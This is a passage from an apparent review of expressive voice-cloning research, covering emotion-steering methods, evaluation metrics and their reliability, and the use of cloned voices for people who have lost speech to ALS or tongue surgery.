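*E3-System* (2026) describes another way to combine a description with a recording. A description gives little detail about how the speech should sound, while a recording conveys it exactly but also carries the other speaker's timbre. The user therefore writes only a phrase, which the system uses to find a suitable recording in a library of a thousand hours of emotional speech. It then transfers the style of that recording to the target voice.

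### Adding a direction to the embedding

None of these methods has a simple control for emotional intensity. EmoKnob, developed at Columbia University, adds one to MetaVoice-1B, an existing cloning model, without further training. It works because a speaker embedding contains some information about the speaker's mood as well as their identity.

The method starts from two recordings of the same person, one neutral and one emotional. Software computes an embedding for each and subtracts the neutral one from the emotional one. Whatever the two share, including most of the speaker's identity, cancels out. Dividing the difference by its length leaves an arrow of length 1, called v, which points from neutral towards the emotion. To make a different person's clone express that emotion, the software takes that person's embedding, e, and computes

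e′ = e + αv

With embeddings of only two numbers, the neutral recording might give (1, 2) and the happy one (4, 6), a difference of (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the person to be cloned has the embedding (2, 5). With α at 0.4, the new embedding is

(2 + 0.4 × 0.6, 5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = (2.24, 5.32)

With α at 0.8, the shift is twice as large, giving (2.48, 5.64), and with α at 0, nothing changes. The direction v determines which emotion the clone expresses, and α determines how strongly it does so.

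Chen and colleagues tested the method on 23 university students, with α at 0.4 and a single pair of recordings for each emotion. The students heard a neutral sentence with and without the added direction and chose the clip that better conveyed the emotion. They chose the altered clip 86% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. All of them chose it for happiness, surprise and sadness, but only 61% did for contempt. They were less accurate at choosing the right emotion from two labels, averaging 74% and doing no better than chance for surprise and contempt. When two clips differed only in α, the students picked the stronger one 86% of the time. Each test had just one question per emotion, so one unrepresentative clip could skew a result.

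The example clips can be synthetic instead of coming from an existing collection. For sarcasm, the researchers had a language model write sentences and a commercial service read them aloud, then calculated a direction from ten pairs of clips. Only 14 of the 23 students (61%) found the altered clip more sarcastic, which is hardly better than guessing. The method would have been little help to Colin Portnuff, who wanted to sound "sarcastic or sincere". Adding a single direction to the whole utterance is probably too crude for sarcasm, which often depends on the stress and length of particular words.

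It was unclear whether the same arithmetic would work in a current system that generates speech with a language model. In *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech*, Brito and Candido Junior (2026) looked for the part of Qwen3-TTS that carries emotion. A task vector, in the original sense, is the difference between two sets of model parameters, such as those of a model fine-tuned on angry speech and one fine-tuned on neutral speech. Adding it to another model should make that model's speech angrier. In Qwen3-TTS, it produced noise, calm speech, or general liveliness with stray laughter. Small shifts in the numbers that represent the codec tokens had no effect, and larger shifts produced noise.

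The most revealing experiment combined the tokens of an angry recording with the speaker embedding of a neutral one, and the result sounded calm. The model therefore seems to take emotion mainly from the speaker embedding, even though the tokens contained the whole angry performance. VALL-E has no speaker embedding, so it has to take emotion from the tokens. This difference makes sense because a jointly trained encoder like that of Qwen3-TTS can capture more than the speaker's identity.

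Brito and Candido Junior then calculated a direction much as EmoKnob does, but averaged 50 recordings per emotion from each of four speakers. They left the direction at its natural length, so α = 1 means the average difference between emotional and neutral speech. They tried values up to 2.5 on two other speakers and kept the best for each emotion. A network called emotion2vec compared the clones' emotion with that of real emotional recordings of the same sentences:

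| Emotion | No direction added | Direction added | Typical score of real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Happy | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Sad | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

There was no formal listening test, so these figures depend on how well the network's emotion scores match people's judgments. A direction calculated from a single speaker raised the scores as much on average as the four-speaker direction, but it carried some of that speaker's timbre into the clone. For anger, the clone's similarity to the target speaker fell from 0.95 to 0.74 with the single-speaker direction, but only to 0.91 with the four-speaker direction. Directions calculated from English speech also worked on Brazilian Portuguese speakers, with smaller gains.

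Similar arithmetic also works on the values that pass from one layer of a model to the next. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) builds its direction from the moments of speech that an emotion recogniser rates most expressive. The software adds this direction, then rescales the values to their original overall size to keep the model stable. *EmoShift* (2026) learns its directions through training instead of computing them by subtraction. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) mixes emotions by taking a weighted sum of their directions, such as 0.6 v_happy + 0.4 v_surprised, and then multiplying it by α.

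The user supplies only a few pairs of recordings, which can come from strangers, and a value for α, which sets the intensity of the emotion. Because α is continuous, it controls intensity more finely than a label does. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial service do not have.

### Written instructions

Writing an instruction such as "relieved, but still a little worried" takes less effort than providing any recording, but the system has to connect the words to a sound. *EmoInstruct-TTS* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) processes each instruction in two ways. A language model takes it together with the text and plans the speech. A small network that has learned from real recordings what each emotion sounds like also converts the instruction into an emotion embedding.

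The embedding distinguishes 48 states: 27 fine categories, plus seven main emotions at low, medium and high intensity. To keep the intensities in order, the software gives each level a score during training and adds a penalty whenever two neighbouring levels are less than a margin k apart:

max(0, k − (medium − low)) + max(0, k − (high − medium))

With k at 0.2 and scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 for low, medium and high, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0, so training would push the low and medium scores further apart and leave the high score alone.

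Twenty speech experts took part in the listening tests, with three of them rating each clip. They scored how closely the emotion matched the intended one, from 1 to 5:

| System | Intensity levels, female voice | Intensity levels, male voice | Fine categories, female voice | Fine categories, male voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoInstruct-TTS | 4.25 | 4.10 | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| Only the language model reads the instruction | 3.78 | 3.70 | 3.32 | 3.26 |
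| Only the emotion embedding | 3.99 | 3.86 | 3.48 | 3.20 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.92 | 3.80 | 3.55 | 3.48 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 3.98 | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.44 |

Each route helped, but every system did worse on the fine categories. The margins of error are between 0.12 and 0.22, so the lead over CosyVoice 3 is clearer for the fine categories than for the intensity levels. Users can write any instruction, but the system learned its emotions from those 48 states, so it may respond to an instruction outside them with the nearest one.

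People often know what they want only after hearing a first attempt. Zhang and colleagues built a system that follows instructions describing a change, such as "slightly calmer". It converts existing speech instead of reading text, so it could in principle revise a clone's output. To create training examples, the researchers paired recordings of one speaker in different emotions or at different intensities. Software estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of each recording, then subtracted the first recording's values from the second's. For example, if the first has (−0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the second (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), the change is (0.3, −0.4, 0). A language model used this difference and descriptions of both recordings to put the change into words.

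To carry out an instruction, the system moves the emotion embedding in small steps. This resembles the flow matching used to generate speech, except that the path starts from the recording's emotion instead of random noise. The speaker embedding stays the same.

Commercial services vary in how well they follow instructions. *FlexiVoice* (2026) reports their scores on InstructTTSEval, a benchmark of this ability. In English, Google's Gemini Flash averaged 88.7 out of 100, Hume 71.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS 68.5. Role-play instructions were the hardest, with Hume and GPT-4o mini TTS both scoring about 54. In Chinese, GPT-4o mini TTS averaged only 51.1. Gemini Flash outscored the real recordings, which got 84.3, so the benchmark probably measures how plainly the speech fits the description, not how convincing it is. These models came out before 2026, and newer ones may do better.

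*BatonVoice* (2025) tested systems on long instructions that described a character and a way of speaking. MiniMax's model accepted only an emotion label, and CosyVoice made errors when given the full instruction. For both systems, the researchers had to reduce each description to one of seven labels, losing the rest.

### Tags for laughs and sighs

An instruction can ask for amusement, but a tag in the text is an easier way to place a laugh at a particular point, such as before the last word. *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with two kinds of tag, both written in square brackets. A tag such as "happy" or "fearful" applies to the whole utterance, while "laughs", "sighs", "gasps" or "coughs" produces that sound where the tag appears.

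The model learns tags from labelled recordings. Luna's developers used several audio models to propose the emotion of each recording and the position of each laugh or cough, and sent doubtful cases to people. They then continued training the model on these recordings, mixing in some neutral speech to preserve its accuracy and the speaker's identity.

A model needs many examples to learn a sound such as laughter, but some of them can be of other sounds. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Token Transfer for Data-Efficient Non-Verbal Text-to-Speech* (2026) used an F1 score to measure how reliably a model produced laughs. The score is 1 when the model produces every requested laugh and no others. With 200 examples of laughter, the model scored 0.17. Adding 3,200 examples of coughing raised the score to 0.53, which was higher than the score with 1,600 examples of laughter alone. The model evidently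 learns something general about switching from words to other sounds, which should help with sounds that few recordings contain.

*NVV-SuperBench* (2026) tested 15 systems on 45 types of nonverbal sound, using both human listeners and automatic scores. A system's speech quality was often a poor predictor of how well it produced the requested sounds. Faint mouth sounds and long emotional ones remained difficult. A tag also gives the user little control over the kind of laugh. Unless the reference recording contains a laugh, the model has to infer one from the person's speech, and friends may notice that it differs from the person's real laugh.

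*EmoTra-TTS* (2026) compares commercial systems including ElevenLabs v3, which takes tags, and GPT-4o mini TTS, which takes instructions. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a report by the French company Mistral, compares both kinds of control with the oldest one, a recording of the same speaker in the intended mood. Listeners preferred Voxtral, which used the recording, to ElevenLabs v3 with tags in 51.0% of comparisons, but to Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS with written instructions in only 35.4%. The recording thus did about as well as tags and worse than instructions. However, the three systems differ in much more than their controls, and the comparison used the companies' stock voices instead of clones.

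### Setting pitch, loudness and timing directly

The finest control is over individual phonemes, without specifying an emotion. *CTRLSPEECH* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the pitch, loudness and length of each one. Pitch has 128 settings, nearly all between 65 and 650 Hz, and loudness has 64 settings about one decibel apart. A speaker embedding and a reference recording supply the voice. The user first generates the speech without choosing these settings, then adjusts the parts that sound wrong. CereProc gave Roger Ebert a much cruder version of this control in 2010.

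To test the system, the researchers had it reproduce the pitch and loudness of real recordings. The typical pitch error fell from 68 hertz without these settings to 38 with them, and the loudness error fell from 6.4 to 4.6 decibels. A pitch error of 38 hertz is still about three semitones at the average pitch of a woman's voice. The system controlled timing better, cutting the error in phoneme length by more than half.

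Listeners rated the clones' likeness at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for real recordings, but that test did not involve emotion. The system has no setting for emotion, breathiness or laughter. A user who wants a word to sound surprised has to know to make it higher, louder and longer. That may suit an editor polishing one line of a film, but it is too slow for conversation.

### Changing emotion within a sentence

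The sentence "I thought you'd forgotten, and then I saw the cake" starts in disappointment and ends in delight. A user could generate the two halves separately and join them, but the voice, pace and pitch may jump where they join. *TED-TTS* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates the sentence in one pass and changes the emotion partway through. It uses the existing IndexTTS2 model without further training.

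TED-TTS divides the text into segments and gives each its own emotion embedding, with the same speaker embedding for all. A language model normally uses its whole input to choose each token, so it would mix the emotions together. To prevent this, TED-TTS hides all the emotion embeddings except the one for the current segment. The model can still use the whole text and all the speech it has generated so far, which helps the segments fit together.

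To switch at the right moment, the software has to know which word the model is currently speaking. The model's attention, the weights that show which parts of the input it is consulting, gives a clue, but a noisy one. The software therefore keeps a running estimate and updates it for every speech token:

1. It shifts the previous estimate slightly forward, because speech moves through a text in order.
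2. It picks the attention weights that agree best with this prediction.
3. It multiplies the prediction by those weights, position by position, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the prediction for three neighbouring words is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the attention weights are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Multiplying them word by word gives 0.02, 0.18 and 0.12, and dividing these by their sum, 0.32, gives a new estimate of about (0.06, 0.56, 0.38). The second word is still the most likely position, even though the third has the highest attention weight. When the estimated position enters the next segment, the software reveals the next emotion embedding.

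Fifteen listeners compared TED-TTS with ordinary IndexTTS2, whose segments the researchers generated separately and joined. They rated how natural the changes of emotion sounded and how well each emotion matched the request:

| Language and emotion input | Natural transitions: TED-TTS | Natural transitions: IndexTTS2 | Emotion match: TED-TTS | Emotion match: IndexTTS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, recordings | 4.20 | 2.98 | 3.42 | 4.07 |
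| Chinese, recordings | 4.07 | 3.02 | 3.62 | 3.87 |
| English, descriptions | 4.22 | 3.44 | 3.64 | 3.42 |
| Chinese, descriptions | 4.04 | 2.71 | 3.84 | 3.56 |

The transitions were much smoother in every case. Compared with separate generation, the emotions came through less well when recordings supplied them and slightly better when descriptions did, though most of these differences are within the margin of error of about 0.3. Some loss is understandable because each segment continues the speech before it, so some of the earlier mood may carry over, whereas separately generated segments have no earlier speech to continue.

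The user can supply an emotional recording or a description for each segment and set the segment's length. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 30,000 texts to automatically divide plain text into segments and give each one an emotion and a duration. Emotion control increases computing time by about a quarter, but generating the speech still takes less time than playing it.

TED-TTS switches from one emotion to the next and has no setting for the states in between, such as when disappointment turns to disbelief. *EmoTra-TTS* aims to make these transitions smooth. *Post-Training Zero-Shot TTS for Fine-Grained Emotion and Duration Control via Natural Language* (2026) instead changes the model, rewarding it in training when an emotion recogniser detects the requested emotion in each segment. The reward also depends on the accuracy of the words and the similarity to the speaker.

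## Does stronger emotion make a clone sound less like the person?

Fear and anger change the pitch, loudness, pace and quality of a person's voice. A clone that expresses fear convincingly therefore has to sound different from its reference recording, which is usually calm. But the usual measure of likeness, speaker similarity (SIM), is highest when the clone stays close to that recording.

Voice and emotion may also be hard to separate inside the model. Brito and Candido Junior found that Qwen3-TTS takes emotion mainly from the speaker embedding, which also determines the voice. For one speaker, the average embeddings of neutral and angry speech had a cosine similarity of 0.988, so a very small shift in the embedding is enough to make a calm voice angry. A slightly wrong shift might change the voice as well.

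### How training can flatten a voice

Many developers finish training a cloning model with reinforcement learning, so the result depends on how they score its speech. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes a system scored on the accuracy of its words and its similarity to the reference recording. Accuracy counts five times as much as similarity for the first few hundred training steps, then similarity counts five times as much as accuracy. No part of the score measures expression. If the reference is calm, an excited version gains nothing for its excitement and may lose points for similarity, so training probably favours calm speech.

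Rewarding a model only for accuracy can also flatten its speech. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean model on one woman's side of customer calls, then rewarded it for speech that a recogniser could transcribe accurately. The character error rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the pitch varied less. When 27 listeners compared clips in pairs, this version ranked last of nine.

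Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised the similarity scores but made training unstable. The model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, and the error rate rose to 43%. Training on human judgements worked better. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 200 judgements of which of two clips was better and trained the model on them. Listeners ranked the version from the second round first, slightly ahead of the model before any of this training.

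### Taking the delivery from the text

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, wanted Qwen3-TTS to take the voice from the reference recording and the delivery from the new text. They trained it further in three stages:

1. **Preference pairs.** A language model wrote texts that called for varied delivery. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS and Qwen3-TTS both read them, and another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked that Google's reading suited the text better. Voice conversion software then put the preferred readings into the voices of 500 people. The result was 20,000 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reading.
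2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model generated four versions of each sentence, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four.
3. **Self-distillation.** One copy of the model received a flat reference recording and another received an expressive one. At every step, training moved the first copy's predictions for the next token towards the second copy's. The model thus learned to respond to a flat recording as it would to an expressive one.

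The first stage uses direct preference optimisation. For any reading y, let r(y) be the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading has become since training began. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start both values of r are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reading and halves that of the rejected one, the difference is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. With β at 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

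The score in the second stage combines four rewards:

R = R_prosody + R_similarity + 0.1 R_quality + 0.1 R_accuracy

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplies the prosody reward by rating how well the delivery suits the text. The other three rewards are likeness to the speaker (SIM), word accuracy and an automatic estimate of sound quality. Expression and likeness have equal weight.

The emotion score in the table comes from the EmergentTTS-Eval benchmark and runs from 0 to 100. Listeners gave the ratings in the last two columns on a scale from 1 to 5, with margins of error between 0.05 and 0.14.

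| Model | Emotion score | English SIM | Chinese SIM | Likeness rating | Expressiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-TTS | 18.5 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| After preference pairs | 66.8 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.6 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3.95 | 3.75 |
| After self-distillation | 81.2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

Over the whole process, emotion rose steeply and likeness fell, but likeness did not fall at every stage. Reinforcement learning raised the emotion score, the English SIM and the likeness rating, and listeners then rated the model almost as close to the speaker as the original. The last stage added nearly 12 points to the emotion score, but it did not change the expressiveness rating and it lowered the likeness rating again.

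The gains extended to new voices. The emotion score rose from 4.9 to 72.4 for five speakers who were not in the training data, and from 32.1 to 90.0 for five who were.

Hu and colleagues showed the conflict more directly by repeating the second stage without the prosody reward. The emotion score for one speaker was then 62.9 rather than 92.3, while English SIM was 0.66 rather than 0.62. Before this stage the model had scored 89.8 for emotion, apparently on the same speaker, and the original Qwen3-TTS had scored 65.2. Rewarding only likeness, sound quality and accuracy seems to have undone everything the model had learned about emotion from the preference pairs.

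Twenty listeners also made a total of 3,360 blind comparisons. The original model's output depended heavily on its reference recording. Listeners preferred the clone made from an expressive reference 75.7% of the time and the one made from a flat reference 19.2% of the time. When both models received the same flat reference, listeners preferred the final model 67.4% of the time and the original 25.7%. This is good evidence that the training helps someone who has only a flat recording. It does not show how much the last stage contributed, because listeners did not compare the final model with the one before it.

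### How reliable are the emotion scores?

*EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 texts that are hard to read aloud well. They fall into six categories: emotions, nonverbal sounds and emphasis, questions, foreign words, complicated sentences, and difficult items such as web addresses and formulas. A typical text in the emotions category contains a long quotation in which one feeling builds up and then gives way to another.

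An AI model, normally Gemini 2.5 Pro, hears two readings of each text. One comes from the system under test and the other from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS. The judge gives each a score from 0 to 3, explains its reasons and names a winner or a tie. The system's final score is its win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A tie counts as half a win, so a system with 200 wins, 40 ties and 40 losses on the 280 emotion texts would score 220 / 280 = 78.6%. Two equally good systems would each score 50%. The original Qwen3-TTS scored 18.5%, so it lost most of its comparisons with the OpenAI model, while the final version won most of its own.

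Manku and colleagues checked the judge against eight people who compared 512 pairs of clips. The judge and the people ranked eight systems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.905. But agreement on order is a lenient test, because a judge can order systems correctly and still be badly wrong about the gaps between them. A weaker judge, Qwen 2.5 Omni, reached 0.881 even though it rated nearly every system close to 50%. Gemini also sometimes flagged pronunciation errors that were not there.

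Scores also depend heavily on the voice. One OpenAI model scored 61.6% on emotions with the Alloy voice and 88.8% with Ballad. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 86.6% on emotions, but the system's developers first had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite all the texts, so that figure is not comparable with Hu and colleagues' 81.2.

Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched people's choices on 80.1% of pairs, where guessing between two clips would give 50%. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over hundreds of texts. But Gemini also checked the preference pairs and supplied the prosody reward, so the voice model could have learned whatever Gemini overvalues. The training texts also covered the benchmark's six categories. The listeners' ratings are better evidence, and they show a more modest gain in expressiveness, from 3.40 to 3.75.

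Many researchers use an easier measure, which compares emotion embeddings, usually from a network called emotion2vec, in the same way that SIM compares speaker embeddings. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on real speech. They checked whether a reference clip got a higher similarity with a clip of the same emotion than with a clip of a different one, which would happen half the time by chance.

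Emotion2vec was tested on whether it could pick which of two clips matched the emotion of a reference clip. When all three clips had the same speaker and the same words, it was right 63% of the time on one collection of recordings and 50% on another. When only the clip with the wrong emotion shared the reference's words, accuracy fell to 3% and 20%, so its scores mostly reflected the words. Accuracy also fell below 50% when only the clip with the wrong emotion shared the reference's speaker. Versions of emotion2vec trained further on emotion labels did better, but were right only 50% to 53% of the time when only the clip with the wrong emotion shared the reference's words.

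Five researchers also compared pairs of clones and chose the one in each pair whose emotion was closer to that of the reference recording. On 400 pairs where at least four agreed, the further-trained versions matched their choice 52% to 65% of the time. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the measure rewards copying the sound of the reference more than conveying its emotion.

This weakens the evidence for Brito and Candido Junior's emotion directions, which they measured with one of those versions. Differences in speaker and wording could not have skewed their measurements, but even without that problem, the version they used picked the right emotion only 65% of the time in Tsai and colleagues' test. Their large increase for anger probably reflects a real change, but a small increase would be weak evidence of one.

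### Does a lower SIM mean a lost identity?

A clone's SIM could fall because the clone no longer sounds like the person, or because the encoder treats an emotional voice as a different speaker's. Comparing calm and angry recordings of a real person can separate these explanations, since the speaker is the same in both.

*InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measured the equal error rates of 12 encoders on recordings of people expressing different emotions. Software accepts two clips as the same person when their similarity exceeds a threshold. The equal error rate is the share of matching pairs it wrongly rejects when the threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts the same share of mismatched pairs. Guessing gives 50%.

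| Clips compared | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral with neutral | 8.3% |
| Neutral with calm | 13.6% |
| Angry with angry | 19.9% |
| Neutral with angry | 23.8% |
| Neutral with fearful | 25.6% |

Emotion therefore roughly tripled the error rate in the worst cases, even though the speakers were the same. Five of the 12 encoders were not trained to recognise speakers, which probably raises all these figures. Kamel and colleagues also could not confirm that every test used the intended encoder.

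The effect seems smaller in less theatrical speech. *x-vectors meet emotions* (2020) reports that, on podcast recordings, the error rate rose from 9.0% when both clips were neutral to 13.0% when one was neutral and the other angry. In *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used software to group clips by speaker and scored how well the groups matched the true speakers, with 1 being a perfect match. On recordings of acted conversations, the score with an older encoder fell from 0.34 for neutral speech to 0.16 for emotional speech. With the newer ECAPA-TDNN encoder, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.67.

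Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to synthetic speech in *Diagnose, Then Refine*. They compared each emotional clip with a neutral recording of the speaker and with five recordings of that speaker expressing the intended emotion. Refiner is their own system, built on EmoVoice.

| System | SIM with neutral recording | SIM with emotional recordings |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
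| EmoVoice | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Refiner | 0.68 | 0.77 |

CosyVoice 2, which expressed the emotions least well, came first on the usual measure and last on the other. Song and colleagues infer that expressive systems score lower on the usual measure mainly because of the emotion, not because they reproduce the speaker's voice less well. But two different people may also score higher when both are angry than when one is calm, which the researchers did not test. Some of the speakers may also have been in Refiner's training data.

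Another of their results points to a real loss of identity. When Refiner reworked its own output repeatedly, SIM fell from 0.66 after one round to 0.60 after three, even when the intended delivery was neutral. The drop probably came from small errors in the voice that built up because each new round started from synthetic speech, rather than from emotion.

Hu and colleagues argue that some of the drop in their model's SIM must reflect a real loss of likeness, because listeners' likeness ratings fell too. The test material supports this. They measured SIM on Seed-TTS-eval, and few of its sentences are likely to call for strong emotion, so emotion cannot explain the whole drop unless the training also made the model theatrical on plain text. SIM fell most in the first stage of training, where the preferred readings were Google's voices converted to sound like other people. Any imperfection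 in that conversion would have taught the model a slightly wrong voice.

The remaining likeness is considerable. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports SIM scores for real audiobook recordings, which average 0.66 for two clips of the same person and 0.09 for clips of two different people. Half of the same-person pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.76. If the encoders are comparable, the final model's 0.59 is near the bottom of that range but far above the average for different people.

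Emotion affects human listeners too, so their likeness ratings are an imperfect check on SIM. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* describes a test in which listeners judged whether two real clips came from the same speaker. Listeners who didn't know the voices were right for 68.8% of less expressive pairs and 59.6% of highly expressive pairs. Among listeners who knew the voices, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 71.6%.

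Most of those extra errors came from mistaking two people for one. When both clips came from the same person, listeners who knew the voice recognised this 72.5% of the time with less expressive speech and 69.4% with highly expressive speech. For strangers, the figures were 57.0% and 52.4%. Friends and relatives would therefore judge emotional clones better than strangers too, preferably by comparing them with real recordings of the person in the same mood. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report such a test.

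## How well do clones serve people who have lost their speech?

Friends and relatives are the main audience for the voice clone of a person who can no longer talk, and they usually hear it from an augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) device. AAC covers anything that supports or replaces natural speech, from gestures and letter boards to computers that read typed text aloud. The user of such a computer picks letters, words or symbols with a finger, a switch, a head-controlled pointer or an eye tracker, and a synthetic voice speaks the message.

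Many users have motor neurone disease, also called amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually weakens the muscles, including those used for speech. More than 80% of people with the disease eventually cannot meet their daily needs by talking (Cave, 2024, *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*). Most lose their speech entirely, often within 18 months of the first symptoms. Other people lose their speech suddenly, to a stroke, a head injury or an operation for cancer. Those with lifelong conditions such as cerebral palsy may never have spoken clearly.

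People with motor neurone disease often regard losing their speech as one of its worst effects. A voice conveys a person's mood, humour, background, health and gender, and a stock voice gets many of these wrong. Some people therefore bank their voice, recording it while they still can so that a company can later make a synthetic version. They may have little time to do this, because they need to record before their speech becomes badly slurred. *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* recommends introducing augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) once a patient's speech slows to below 100 words a minute, because slowing is a fairly good sign that listeners will soon have trouble understanding.

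A banked voice does not speed up communication, and Cave warns that people who bank their voices may not realise this. AAC devices typically produce 8 to 20 words a minute, according to Cave. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while some people's devices produce only about two. A ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to say, 30 to 75 seconds to enter at Cave's speeds, and five minutes at two words a minute.

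### A voice recorded before tongue surgery

People with motor neurone disease often have some months to record their voice, but a patient with tongue cancer may have only days before surgery. In advanced cases, surgeons remove half of the tongue or more (major glossectomy), and many patients are hard to understand afterwards. Researchers have tried voice banking before removal of the larynx, but *Prognostic Value of Primary Total Glossectomy in Tongue Cancer* describes its use before removal of the tongue as largely unexplored.

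Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, tested the idea at a cancer hospital in Bengaluru, India. They enrolled 34 patients who could still speak intelligibly and used an iPhone to record each one talking about work, family and the illness for 30 to 60 seconds. Eight of the 34 recordings (nearly a quarter) were too poor to use, even though they were made in a sound-treated room, which is better for recording than most homes. Patients cannot record their old voice again after the operation.

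For the other 26 patients, the researchers took 10 to 12 seconds from the start of the recording, removed the noise and cloned the voice with IndicF5, a relative of F5-TTS for Indian languages. Fifteen patients spoke Kannada, eight Indian English, two Tamil and one Hindi. The standard English version of F5-TTS did not keep the Indian accent well enough, so the researchers spelled the English text phonetically in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and gave that to IndicF5.

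The clones' average similarity to the original recordings was 0.93 with the Resemblyzer encoder, 0.97 with WavLM and 0.81 with ECAPA-TDNN. These averages were within 0.06 of those Dange and colleagues got by comparing parts of the same patient's recording with one another, and well above those they got by comparing different patients' recordings. This is good evidence that the clones captured timbre, though the test was lenient because each reference clip came from the same recording used for scoring. The encoders also gave conflicting scores for individual patients. One patient's clones scored 0.96 with WavLM but 0.50 with ECAPA-TDNN.

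At the first check-up after surgery, the patients listened to samples of their clones and rated 18 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A family member did the same separately. The means below come from the scores the study lists for each patient.

| Group of statements | What they asked | Patients' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this recognisably the patient's voice? | 4.50 |
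| Authenticity | Does it represent the patient truthfully? | 4.46 |
| Naturalness | Does it sound like a person? | 3.96 |
| Similarity | Do the voice and accent match the patient's? | 3.54 |
| Endorsement | Would you use and recommend it? | 3.50 |
| Emotional acceptance | Is it comfortable to hear? | 2.54 |

The 26 scores for emotional acceptance averaged 2.54, below the neutral score of 3, and only two patients scored above 3. So most patients accepted the voice as their own but did not much like hearing it. They heard it soon after an operation on their tongue, so it may have reminded them of what they had lost. Many people also dislike recordings of themselves. The clones kept the delivery of the original recordings too, in which the patients talked about their illness shortly before cancer surgery. The study did not test any of these explanations.

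Families rated identity and authenticity about the same as patients did, and everything else about half a point higher. That would put their score for emotional acceptance at around 3, which is still neutral.

The questionnaire was new and the researchers have not validated it. Oddly, patients were a full point more confident that the voice was theirs than that it sounded like them, although the two groups of statements mean nearly the same thing. Patients also knew that their hospital was running the study and may have rated the clones generously out of politeness. This possibility makes the high scores less convincing and the low score for emotion more convincing.

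Dange and colleagues only had the patients listen to prepared samples and did not test the clones in conversation. Making each voice took about half an hour on the hospital's computer. It is unclear how many of the patients needed a clone, because 21 of the 26 lost only half of the tongue and some of them may still speak well enough not to need a device. The study shows that a hospital can make a recognisable clone from a short recording before surgery, but whether the clone helps anyone communicate is still unknown.

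### An old recording and a parliamentary statement

*Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), which the Australian film and television director Ian Barry wrote with his speech pathologist, describes how he used a clone of his voice for something that mattered to him. Barry's speech began to slur in 2008, but he did not bank his voice until 2024. For the first program, he had to record 50 set phrases and some of his own. It reproduced his speech as it was by then, slow and blurred. Every playback reminded him how far his voice had declined, and he wondered whether to continue.

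In 2025 Barry tried ElevenLabs, which gave him free access because of his diagnosis and cloned his voice from a short recording that predated the disease. He rarely thinks of the clone as synthetic. He finds that it keeps some of the recording's emotional tone, though not the full range of natural speech.

That May he gave an eight-minute opening statement to a parliamentary inquiry into a land dispute. His own speech would have been too slow for the time limit and hard to follow. With the clone, he could write long words and sentences without worrying about pronouncing them. As he played the recording to the minister, who listened and took notes, he noticed that people are also less likely to interrupt a fluent voice.

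Clones are easiest to use for prepared statements, because the speaker writes the text beforehand and nobody else is competing to talk. In group conversations, Barry writes, he waits for a gap, but by the time he starts, someone else is talking or the subject has changed. He was describing his own impaired speech there. The clone has made him clear and fluent, but it would hardly be quicker, since he has to type first and calls the keyboard an often frustrating barrier.

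This is one man's enthusiastic account. He had worked in television and given interviews, so good recordings of his earlier voice existed. El-Wahsh writes that many of her patients come to her after their voices have changed, and some have no earlier recordings. The alternatives are software that repairs an impaired voice or a voice donated by someone else, and these can cost more and sound less like the patient.

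### People with no voice to copy

Some AAC users have never been able to record clear speech. VocaliD's method still needs some sounds from them. Another approach needs none, because the user describes a voice in words and a model generates one to match.

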